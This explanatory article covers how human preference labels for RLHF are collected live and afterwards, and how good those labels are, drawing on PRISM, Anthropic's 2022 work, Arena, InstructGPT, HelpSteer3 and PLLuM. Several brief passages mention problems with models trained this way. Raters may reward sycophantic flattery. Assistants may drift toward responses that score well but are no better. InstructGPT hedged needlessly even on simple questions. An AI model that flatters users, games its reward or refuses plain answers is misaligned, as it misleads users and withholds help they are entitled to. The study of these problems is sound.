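# Human preference data collected during conversations and afterwards: what each records and how good the labels are

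## What a preference label is and when it can be collected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The resulting models write fluently, but their answers are not reliably helpful or safe. Developers therefore train them further, usually first on example answers that people have written and then on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

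A *preference label* is a recorded judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another, or a score that yields such a judgment. Some labels come from a person who picks an answer in the middle of a conversation and carries on. Others are collected later, from the same person looking back or from a stranger reading a record of the conversation.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

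Collecting a label requires a prompt (the user's message and any earlier conversation), two responses to it, and a person who picks one. Developers ask for comparisons largely because they are easy to give. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add, in a statistical survey with the same title, that qualities such as tone or creativity are hard to capture in a single correct answer for a model to copy.

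The label "chosen" means only that the person liked this response better than the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, but developers often reduce the answer to a plain A or B before training. Where people score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, developers can pair a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and infer a preference. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite evidence that these inferred preferences differ significantly from direct rankings.

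A *reward model* is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. Its builders usually take a language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the reward r. They then need a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

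The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model gives response A a score of 2.39 and response B a score of 1.00, the gap is 1.39. Since e^(−1.39) is about 0.25, and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.80, the formula predicts that people choose A about 80% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%.

Fitting a reward model runs the same calculation backwards. If 100 people compared A with B and 80 picked A, the gap that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. A training set doesn't need 100 labels on any one pair, because fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible, and patterns from one pair carry over to similar pairs.

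The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. An 80% share for A can come from one person who picks A four times out of five, or from a group in which four people in five always pick A and the fifth always picks B. The formula assigns both cases the same gap, and it has no term for who judged, when they judged, or what they knew.

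Extensions of the model account for some of this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the gap to represent how reliable the judge is. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the gap of 1.39, the judge is predicted to choose A only 67% of the time. But we cannot tell from choices alone whether the judge is unreliable or the gap is small, because careless labels on two very different responses look just like careful labels on two nearly equal ones.

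Developers use the reward model to score the assistant's responses to many prompts, then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. They subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the model they started with, because the reward model is accurate only for responses fairly similar to those people labeled. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift toward responses that score well but are no better.

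Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The goal just described, high reward minus a penalty for drift, has a known best solution. In that solution the reward of a response depends on how much likelier the trained assistant is to write it than the starting model was, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's term cancels, and r disappears:

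P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(b × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p(A) is the probability that the assistant in training gives to response A, p₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and b is the strength of the penalty. If b is 1, a predicted 80% chance that A is preferred means that the ratio of A's probability to B's is four times what it was at the start. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant itself to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

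Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can be better when labels are scarce or the assumed formula fits people badly, and that DPO is most attractive when the assistant is flexible enough to capture the preferences directly. Both methods learn from the same kind of pairs, so flawed labels can affect the assistant with either method.

### Four things that "live versus retrospective" runs together

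Live and retrospective feedback differ in when the judgment is made, which is the difference people usually have in mind. They also tend to differ in who judges, where the candidate responses come from, and whether the judge knows what happened next. An invented conversation shows how these four differences can occur separately.

A nursing student asks an assistant to help her choose a laptop for under $800, and the screen shows her two responses. Response A recommends one large laptop, on sale for $750, and gives two sentences of reasons. Response B compares two smaller laptops by weight, battery life and keyboard, and ends with a question about how far she carries her bag.

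At the turn, before she types anything else, she picks A because she has read reviews for a month and wants somebody to settle the matter. The conversation continues from A, and several messages later it emerges that she has no access to a socket between eight and four, and that the large laptop may not last that long on a charge. At the end of the chat she looks back and picks B, which raised battery life at once. She buys the large laptop anyway because the sale ends that night. After a week of use she picks A again, having found that the battery does last when she only types notes and that she loves having her slides and notes side by side. A stranger whom the developer pays to read logs, which don't mention her month of reading reviews, picks B because it is thorough and asks a sensible question.

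| When the judgment happens | Judge | What the judge knows of the consequences | Kind of label | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the turn | The student | Nothing yet | Interaction-time | A |
| At the end of the chat | The student | What the rest of the chat brought up | Retrospective | B |
| A week later | The student | How the laptop she bought turned out | Retrospective, with hindsight | A |
| Any time later, from the log | A stranger | What the log contains | Retrospective | B |

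An *interaction-time label* is one that the person having the conversation gives before the conversation moves on. A *retrospective label* is one that this person or someone else gives after the turn or the conversation is over. A retrospective label is also a *hindsight label* if the judge has seen what followed from the response, in reality or in simulation. The student is the *prompt author*, the person who wrote the prompt and wanted the answer, and the stranger is an *outside annotator*. A paid worker who makes up a laptop question in order to rate the answers is not a prompt author, because they aren't looking for a laptop.

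When a label is given is separate from how much the labeller knows about the consequences. If the parcel had been late, the student could have judged the answer after a week and known no more than on the night she ordered. A stranger could also give a hindsight label by reading the log together with her later review of the laptop, without ever having wanted the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists shopping among the tasks whose outcomes may become apparent only later, so that immediate feedback arrives before the user has acted on the answer or checked it.

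People who label in hindsight also know more about one response than the other. The student knows how the large laptop turned out but can only guess about the two in response B. Something similar happens within the chat. Lambert notes that when people label every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen response, so every later message follows from A, and no one sees how the conversation would have gone after B.

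In the example, one assistant wrote both responses, and all four judgments concerned the same pair. The two responses could also come from different companies' models, from an older version of the same model, or partly from a human writer. Developers generally want *on-policy data*, meaning labels on responses from the model in training or a close relative of it, because models write differently and a reward model is most useful on the kinds of writing it was trained on. A developer can take the student's old prompt, have the current model write two new responses, and ask a stranger to choose. The label is then on-policy and retrospective. But nobody has acted on the new responses, so only a simulation could supply their consequences. A hindsight label based on real consequences is always about a response at least as old as the time those consequences took to appear.

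Labels can also come from *implicit feedback*, which is evidence of satisfaction in what users do or say next, collected without asking them for a rating. If the student had written "perfect, ordering it now", a developer could count that in favor of A.

### What makes a label good

The four judgments of the laptop pair disagree, and which one is correct depends on what the label is for. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists seven qualities of human feedback, from the effort it takes to how much a model can learn from it. Four properties matter most for comparing ways to collect labels.

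**Consistency** is whether the same person gives the same label again. It is usually measured by *test-retest agreement*, which is how often a person gives an item the same label on a later occasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), it was 68% after three days. A consistent label also stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the responses or rewording the prompt. A retest measures noise only if the person knows the same things both times, so the student's move from A to B during the chat was not inconsistent, because she had learned something in between.

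**Agreement between people**, or *inter-annotator agreement*, is how often different people give the same label to the same item. Low agreement is harder to interpret than low consistency because it can come from carelessness, real differences in taste, or different readings of the instructions. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In *Position*, a paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that personalized models may be appropriate if people hold different values, but that the developer should fix the question if people have read it differently.

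**Fidelity to what the user wanted** is whether the label matches the prompt author's own wish. A perfectly consistent judge can still fail here, because repeating the question exposes only random error, not systematic error. Someone who always picks the longer response would score 100% on a retest. An annotator who steadily takes "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, would score nearly as high. Metz and colleagues make the related point that bias is difficult to estimate when human feedback is the only source of reward, since there is nothing to compare it with. The user may also not have a preference until asked. Psychologists have long found that people form many preferences on the spot, based on whatever the choice brings to their attention. The student may have had no view on single recommendations versus comparisons until she saw one of each.

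**Fidelity to what served the user** is whether the label picks out the response that left the person better off. Much of current practice treats this as the same thing as what the user wanted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as consequential because short-term signals stand in for what benefits people over time. When a user is choosing a laptop, the one she wants and the one that would serve her best may differ by a few hours of battery life. When a student wants an essay written for her the night before it is due, what she wants can be the opposite of what would serve her, and even a careful record of her choice that night would not show the difference.

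A design can improve one of these properties and worsen another. If the developer instructs outside annotators to prefer any response that compares at least two products, they will agree almost unanimously on B, but the label will be further from what the student wanted when she asked. Asking the student herself gets closer to what she wanted but makes the label harder to check, because a second person who disagrees with her may simply have different needs. Discarding the pairs on which people disagree raises agreement among the rest but, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, excludes cases that are genuinely complex.

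After a week, the student has evidence about what served her that nobody had during the conversation. But she may have forgotten why she wanted a quick answer, and her label now also reflects luck. One faulty battery would have turned her against a recommendation that was sound when she received it.

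## How responses are ranked during a conversation

The student gave an interaction-time label when she picked the short laptop recommendation and carried on typing. Usually, a person types a message, sees two or more responses, and picks one or scores them all. The conversation then continues from the preferred response. The choice therefore shows the developer which response the person liked better and also determines which one the person has to work with next.

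In practice, the person who writes the prompts also has to judge the responses. A separate judge would have to follow the conversation in real time and decide before it could continue, which Lambert considers impractical over several turns. Lambert also describes an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether prompt writers should judge the responses, because they might reward *sycophancy*, meaning flattery or agreement with what they already believe.

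### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how preferences were collected during live conversations. The researchers wanted to know whether people from different backgrounds want different things from AI models. At the end of 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Two groups within the sample roughly matched the UK and US censuses, but the sample as a whole leaned white, Western and educated.

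Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and about what they wanted from an AI model in general. They then moved on to six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to touch on something important to the participant, and two had to be about something that people in their community or country disagree on. Each conversation went like this:

1. The participant chose one of the three types and typed an opening message. One person living in Estonia, for example, asked which ingredients besides rice and shrimp they would need for Thai food, given what local shops sell.
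2. The message went to several models drawn at random from a pool of 21, and up to four responses appeared.
3. The participant scored each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, because people who see that they gave the last response a 70 may use it as an anchor for the next one.
4. The model with the highest score stayed for the rest of the conversation, and the others dropped out. The software broke ties at random.
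5. The participant wrote at least one more message. From here on the winning model wrote two responses to each message, and the participant scored both. One model can supply two different responses because language models choose their words partly at random.

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to vary the length of their conversations between 2 and 10 turns, and the average was 3.4. They held 8,011 conversations, sent 27,172 messages and scored 68,371 responses.

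Participants in this design compared different models only once per conversation, at the opening. Later pairs of responses both came from the winning model, so they were more alike in style and content, and their scores were closer together. If that model answered follow-up questions badly, the participant could give both responses a low score but could not switch to the runner-up.

The models ran live, so the software dropped any that failed or took more than 30 seconds, and the participant then saw fewer than four responses. This can't have happened often, because the dataset has only about 3% fewer responses than the 70,366 it would contain with four for every opening message and two for every later one.

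Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to keep each response to 50 words or fewer, partly to spare the participants and partly so that length would not sway the scores. Most models did not comply, and the average response was 89 words long. Longer responses still scored higher, as did those with numbered lists or a question at the end, while refusals scored lower. Together, these features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

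After each conversation, participants scored the model they had rated highest in the opening turn on qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency. They also scored how much each quality had mattered to their choice. In the survey, before their first conversation, they had rated how important each quality was to them in general. The two sets of post-conversation scores correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with the survey ratings.

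The correlations may be weak partly because the survey answers were too similar to predict much. The average importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness was between 86 and 89 out of 100, and if nearly everyone calls factuality vital, their answers can't be used to predict who will care about it most in a given chat. However, this doesn't explain the weak correlation for values, since answers about whether a model should reflect the person's own values spread widely around an average of 54. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. What people want in a particular conversation may differ from what they want in general, as when someone who usually wants facts asks for a sad story.

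Also, people gave these reasons at the end of the conversation, several messages after the choice, and may partly have made them up to fit what they had picked. So we can't tell from the weak correlation whether the survey or the later explanation better reflects why they set the slider where they did. But the correlation does suggest that a developer can't replace live choices with a questionnaire about what people value.

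### Three other live designs

PRISM was a research project with a fixed budget and end date. Other organisations have also collected comparisons during conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid workers to chat with its early models and compare their responses. Arena, a website called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026, lets volunteers from the public vote on anonymous models. ChatGPT users sometimes see two responses to a message during ordinary use and choose between them.

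| Design | Who judges | Why they take part | When they choose | What the design records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Research participants | £9 an hour | At every turn | A score for each response, later reasons, a survey profile |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Hired workers | Pay, by the task or by the hour | At every turn | The choice and how strong it was |
| Arena | Anyone who visits | Access to leading models and a say in their ranking | When they like | The prompt, the vote and the two models |
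| ChatGPT | People using it for their own ends | They came for an answer and the choice appeared | When the two responses appear | At least the response they picked |

Anthropic's workers could ask for help with any text-only task. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from it. In a separate version of the task, the workers tried to provoke harmful behavior (*red-teaming*) and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, typically about four per conversation.

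The workers marked how strongly they preferred one response. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference. They gave the workers little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers by the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations rather than by the quality of their choices, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting things are better judges. When researchers at Anthropic later labeled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

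When Bai and colleagues drew up their list of preferred workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. PRISM suggests why this matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody, and smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. The model that did best among the American participants was the top choice in only 45% of the opening comparisons where it appeared, so even the best choice left many people unsatisfied.

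In the red-teaming data, each conversation continued from the chosen response and got worse with each choice, so after a few turns both responses were replies to an exchange that had already gone wrong. Bai and colleagues chose this design because it let workers fully exploit a model's weaknesses, but they came to believe that it made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others let people mostly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. In the follow-up paper *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained their initial assistant on the helpfulness comparisons alone.

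One clear advantage of live collection for Anthropic was that the labels were on-policy. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained their models roughly weekly on the new labels and gave the updated models to the workers, who therefore judged better responses as the models improved.

**Arena's voters** are volunteers. In Battle Mode, a visitor types a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, the same two models answer any follow-up messages until the visitor votes. The site then reveals their names and draws new models for the next response. A vote can therefore follow one exchange or many, and, unlike in PRISM, the winning model doesn't continue the conversation.

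Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a brand. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a vote counts toward the public ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were anonymous. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one score for each model instead of one for each response. Arena publishes some of its voting data, including prompt text, the pairs of models and the outcomes. It also shares some of the feedback with model developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

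In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. Arena had counted just over 3 million votes in April 2025. The 2026 figures come to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations took place in a mode without voting, but many visitors evidently use the models without judging them, so the votes come from a self-selected group.

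Visitors' other motive for voting is to influence developers. LMArena told them that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. This is plausible, since *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena is also moving beyond votes. Angelopoulos describes a newer service that measures whether an AI agent completed a long, multi-step task and how often it made things up.

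**ChatGPT's users**, unlike everyone above, came for something other than ranking responses. Lambert reproduces a screen that showed him responses from two test versions of ChatGPT, and remarks that the two responses were very close in content. He compares such screens to the experiments that technology companies run on a small share of their users to test new features. Some applications use the users' choices to train future models, and others use them only to compare existing models.

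### Real questions and invented ones

The best argument for having people rank responses during a conversation is that they may need the answer. The participant in Estonia knew what the local shops stocked and could tell whether a list of Thai ingredients was useful. Another PRISM participant wanted to know how to support a younger brother who was exploring his gender expression. People who ask such questions can judge whether an answer helps them without having to imagine someone else's needs.

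But people in a live conversation may still have no real need for an answer. In the same dataset, some opening messages were pieces of the study's instructions, which participants had apparently pasted in to start the conversation. Anthropic's workers had to think of things to ask for as part of the job, so, like the worker who made up a laptop question, they could end up judging answers they had no use for. Bai and colleagues discouraged them from repeating themselves, and suspected that this had led the most experienced ones to more esoteric conversations.

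The instructions also changed which models did well. In PRISM's conversations about controversial topics, a small open model called Zephyr-7B ranked high and Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse. In conversations on any topic, the order reversed. OpenAI's GPT models did much better than in PRISM when Kirk and colleagues ran their ranking method on data from Chatbot Arena, where people asked more about coding and practical tasks. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in the prompts, the people and the incentives could all have contributed. A developer who trained an assistant on one of these datasets could easily optimize for the wrong thing if its users asked other kinds of questions.

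Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred different responses even when they had independently typed the same opening message, so different questions weren't the only cause of disagreement. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists.

Visitors to Arena may also ask invented questions. The site invites them to try unreleased models under codenames, and an obvious way to try a model is to give it a puzzle whose answer you already know. The resulting vote is accurate about whether the model solved the puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about which model would help someone who doesn't know the answer and has to rely on the response. ChatGPT's comparison screen provides better evidence of this, since its users mostly bring questions they would have asked anyway.

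### Waiting, interruptions and getting on with the task

In a live conversation, the time a response takes can affect how the user labels it. Lambert notes that since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, users can take a very quick reply as a sign that the model is less intelligent. Someone else who reads the log later sees both responses at once and doesn't experience this difference in speed. A reward model scores only the text, so it may treat a user's reaction to the response time as a preference for the wording.

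For some of Anthropic's data, the system wrote several candidate responses, most often 16, and used an early reward model to pick which ones to show. The workers told Bai and colleagues that conversations with these models were slower, and the researchers raised their pay to make up for the lost earnings. A worker paid by the task has a reason to choose quickly when the system is slow, whatever they think of the responses.

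PRISM avoided long waits by leaving out of the comparison any response that took more than 30 seconds. This did little harm with the models of 2023. Reasoning models, however, can take minutes on a hard question, so the same limit today would tend to remove their responses to the questions where the extra work is most useful. The remaining comparisons would look complete but would not cover those cases.

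Outside events can also interrupt a conversation. During PRISM's data collection, attackers twice flooded the website with traffic and cut participants off. Most returned to finish hours or days later, and Kirk and colleagues warn that these participants' data may differ from the rest. Someone who returns the next day still gives an interaction-time label, but may no longer be thinking about the question in the same way.

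The ChatGPT screen interrupts the user's work. Someone halfway through fixing a spreadsheet gets two long responses to read instead of one. If the responses are nearly the same, as Lambert's were, the user gains almost nothing by reading both carefully, and clicking on either one gets them back to the spreadsheet. We should expect some careless choices as a result, and other designs have them too.

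Even people who choose carefully rarely check facts. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click. The problem is worse with claims that take longer to check, because people who want to continue the conversation will judge them by how convincing they sound. Kirk and colleagues also doubt whether their participants could rate accuracy reliably, and found signs that formatting and first impressions affected the scores.

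People who want to continue the conversation can also choose a response that they don't think is the best answer. Kirk and colleagues admit that participants might have given the top score to a "bad" model because an offensive or controversial one would be more interesting to talk to for the next few turns, or because they wanted to try to break its rules. Someone planning a holiday might choose three rough ideas over a finished itinerary because the ideas are easier to build on, even though the itinerary could be the better answer for someone who planned to stop there. The recorded label would be the same whether people chose a response as the best answer or as the best one to continue from. Scoring responses on a slider doesn't separate these reasons, since participants had to give the highest score to the model they wanted to keep.

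## How responses are ranked after the conversation

In the laptop example, a stranger read the log of the student's conversation and picked response B. Nobody was waiting for this person to decide. A developer who collects labels this way can therefore divide the work into steps, give each step to different people, and repeat any step that goes badly. It usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects prompts from logs of real conversations, from public datasets, or from hired writers.
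2. One or more models write several responses to each prompt, all in one batch.
3. Annotators study written instructions on what makes a response good and practice on examples that experts have already labeled.
4. They rank the responses or score each one separately, sometimes adding a short reason.
5. Reviewers check some of the work. The developer then merges any labels that different people gave the same item and turns the results into pairs for training.

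Developers often pay a data company to find and manage the annotators. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers a new batch of labels every week for six weeks. The two sides use the first batches to sort out the instructions, and the developer expects to throw away more labels from these batches than from later ones.

### The first collections

In 2020, OpenAI collected labels for a single task, summarizing texts, by having labelers compare two summaries of the same text. The company's later paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when they labeled comparisons themselves. The researchers set the standard that labelers follow, so we shouldn't expect labelers to agree much more often.

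The 2022 paper describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of its prompts came from customers who used the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them there that it could use their data for training. Labelers wrote the rest, mainly to train the first version, because few customers were giving the older models plain instructions.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking nine responses is much faster than making 36 separate comparisons, but the pairs are not independent. Each response appears in eight pairs, so a labeler who misreads one can get as many as eight pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular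 examples instead of general patterns. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together.

OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's live workers, who had little guidance, agreed with researchers much less often, 63% of the time. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from OpenAI's detailed instructions, because the prompts and models also differed, and OpenAI measured agreement between contractors rather than with researchers. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for most of the training data we don't know whether a second person would have agreed.

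In the OpenAssistant project in 2023, volunteers did almost every step. They wrote prompts, wrote replies as the assistant, and ranked the replies. *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 161,000 messages in 35 languages, with more than 460,000 ratings from 13,500 volunteers. The project stored its conversations as trees, in which one message can have several replies and each reply several follow-ups. Someone can therefore continue later from a low-ranked reply, though this is usually not the person who asked the question.

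### HelpSteer3-Preference

According to Lambert, the largest recent sets of human preference labels released openly by a model developer come from the chip company NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one with 40,476 items, labeled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They criticize earlier collections such as OpenAssistant for simple prompts and weak quality checks, and wanted better labels.

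The prompts came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and the two responses to each prompt came from different models in a pool of 17. Annotators judged only the responses to the last message. Wang and colleagues didn't want any of ChatGPT's own text in the dataset, so they had the models in the pool rewrite its earlier replies. The users' later messages were therefore reactions to replies that the annotators never saw. If a user had asked ChatGPT to shorten the second item on its list, for example, the rewritten reply might have a different second item or no list at all. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these rewritten conversations before labeling began and found that unnatural ones were rare.

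Three to five people independently judged each item on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also mark both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues then combined the labels as follows:

- They dropped the item if even one person had marked both responses as invalid.
- They kept the three scores that were closest together and ignored the others.
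- They dropped the item if those three scores were still more than two points apart.
- They averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

Suppose five people give an item scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three scores closest to each other are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to a final label of 2, "Response 2 is better". The final label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred Response 1.

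Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.890 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting for more than small ones. They attribute this partly to the filtering. The figure covers only the labels that remained after filtering, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 73%. The filtered labels were still useful, since reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on them scored about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two standard tests.

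### Three ways of labeling in one Polish corpus

PLLuM, the Polish Large Language Model project, is a government-funded effort to build models that write good Polish and know the country. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, put its preference data at over 40,000 manually annotated items. The project collected some of them live and the others retrospectively. The breakdown in Seweryn and colleagues gives about the same total if each turn of a live dialogue counts as one item:

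| Format | What annotators did | Items | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Two people each scored a different response to the same prompt | 9,134 prompts | 9,134 |
| Ranking | Annotators put four responses in order | 19,178 prompts | 58,454 |
| Live dialogue | Annotators wrote messages and picked the best of three responses at each turn | 11,953 turns in 1,740 dialogues | 26,808 |

For ratings, annotators scored a response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including truthfulness, safety and correct Polish, and the response with the higher average was chosen. A different annotator scored each response without seeing the other, so a response could win because its annotator was more lenient. The developers also required the chosen response to average at least 4.5, so it could lose no more than three of the 35 possible points. A response that scored 1 for truthfulness lost four points, so it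 couldn't be chosen even if it got full marks for everything else.

Ranking avoids the problem of some annotators being stricter than others, because one person compares all four responses. But many annotators struggled with four long responses and tended to favor the first or the last. The researchers therefore shortened the responses and moved complicated prompts to the rating task.

In the live dialogues, all three models continued from the chosen response, so none dropped out as the losing models did in PRISM. If all three responses were wrong, the annotator had to write a correct one, often by fixing one of the three, and the dialogue continued from that. Seweryn and colleagues found that live collection soon became faster than the other two methods, partly because each turn gives at least two preference pairs.

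They also compared the three formats by training the same model separately on each. A second model then compared the trained model's answers with human-written reference answers on seven qualities, such as safety, factual accuracy and conciseness. On average, it judged 79.2% of the answers at least as good as the reference after training on live dialogues, 78.9% after training on rankings and 71.5% after training on ratings. The first two figures are for the best of several ways of selecting pairs.

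Live dialogues and rankings therefore did equally well, but we can't conclude from this whether the timing of judgments matters, because the three formats also differed in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. For example, 919 of the ranked prompts were red-teaming attacks, while none of the rated ones were. This may be one reason the model trained on ratings produced harmful content in about 30% of the relevant tests, compared with 2% for the model trained on rankings.

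The amount of data also mattered. When the researchers used only one pair from the last turn of each dialogue, the average fell from 79.2% to 64.0%, about twice the gap between ratings and rankings. They compared trained models, not the labels themselves, so the results don't show which format produced the most consistent judgments.

### What distance makes possible

Annotators who judge responses after the conversation have time to check facts, which Anthropic's live workers often failed to do. Seweryn and colleagues required their annotators to check factual responses against reliable websites, and accepted a smaller dataset as a result. The live annotators also had to reject false answers, so paid workers can do some checking during a conversation too.

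However, checking can also change which questions enter the data. The Polish annotators could reject any item that they couldn't check quickly or that needed specialist knowledge. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes the whole family of models, reports that such rejections were limited to 5% for rating and 40% for ranking. Under the 40% limit, many hard questions could be missing from the ranking data, and these may be the questions for which users most need a reliable answer.

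Developers can keep more of the hard questions by hiring specialists. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for programming prompts, and fluency for prompts in other languages. In a live conversation, the judge is the person who asked the question, often because they didn't know the answer, but a developer who already has the prompt can look for someone who does. The Polish project also chose its judges to protect people, sending toxic and controversial prompts only to staff with extra training. Developers can have several people judge the same item to help detect careless labels.

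Developers can also reuse old prompts. Users wrote the prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference no later than April 2024, but the responses came from models that were popular that August. Getting on-policy labels this way can be difficult because the model may have changed by the time the labels arrive. Lambert notes that developers must book annotators for subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

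Researchers can include deliberately bad responses because nobody needs to act on them. Seweryn and colleagues told some of their models to lie, ramble, insult people or answer off topic, so that annotators would see a range from unacceptable to satisfactory. It would be wrong to show such responses to someone who needed help. But pairs in which one response is obviously terrible may teach a model little about choosing between two decent answers. Seweryn and colleagues recommend labeling obviously terrible rejected responses separately from decent ones and controlling how many of each go into training.

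### Whose preference the label records

An outside annotator has to work out what someone else wanted, usually from the text alone. Written instructions help, but they also contain the developer's own view of what people should want. The developers of these collections ranked the qualities of a response differently:

| Labels | What counts most | What counts less |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, for training | Helpfulness to the user | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
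| InstructGPT, for final tests | Truthfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness, in most cases |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness | Clarity, with length and complexity mainly used to break ties |
| PLLuM rankings | Truthfulness and helpfulness | Correct Polish, then safety, fairness, coherence and conciseness |

The two InstructGPT rows show how much this can matter. Suppose one response solves the user's problem but contains a doubtful claim, and another is accurate but less useful. A contractor who followed the training instructions would often have to choose the first, but in the final tests the same contractor might have to choose the second, even if their own opinion of the two responses hadn't changed.

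Some rules clearly improve the labels. Wang and colleagues gave the example of a user asking who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Under their instructions, the first is better, even though it contains more mistakes, because it correctly answers the user's question. An annotator who only counted errors would wrongly choose the second.

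Other rules cover matters of taste. Wang and colleagues asked their programming annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. A user who wants a single line to paste into a script may not need either. The resulting labels don't record whether the annotators liked the comments or were following a rule, so a reward model trained on them can't learn the difference.

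OpenAI's researchers told labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that this instruction was why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting labels under a different instruction.

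The developer's preferences also affect who labels the responses. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model was therefore aligned partly to the researchers' preferences.

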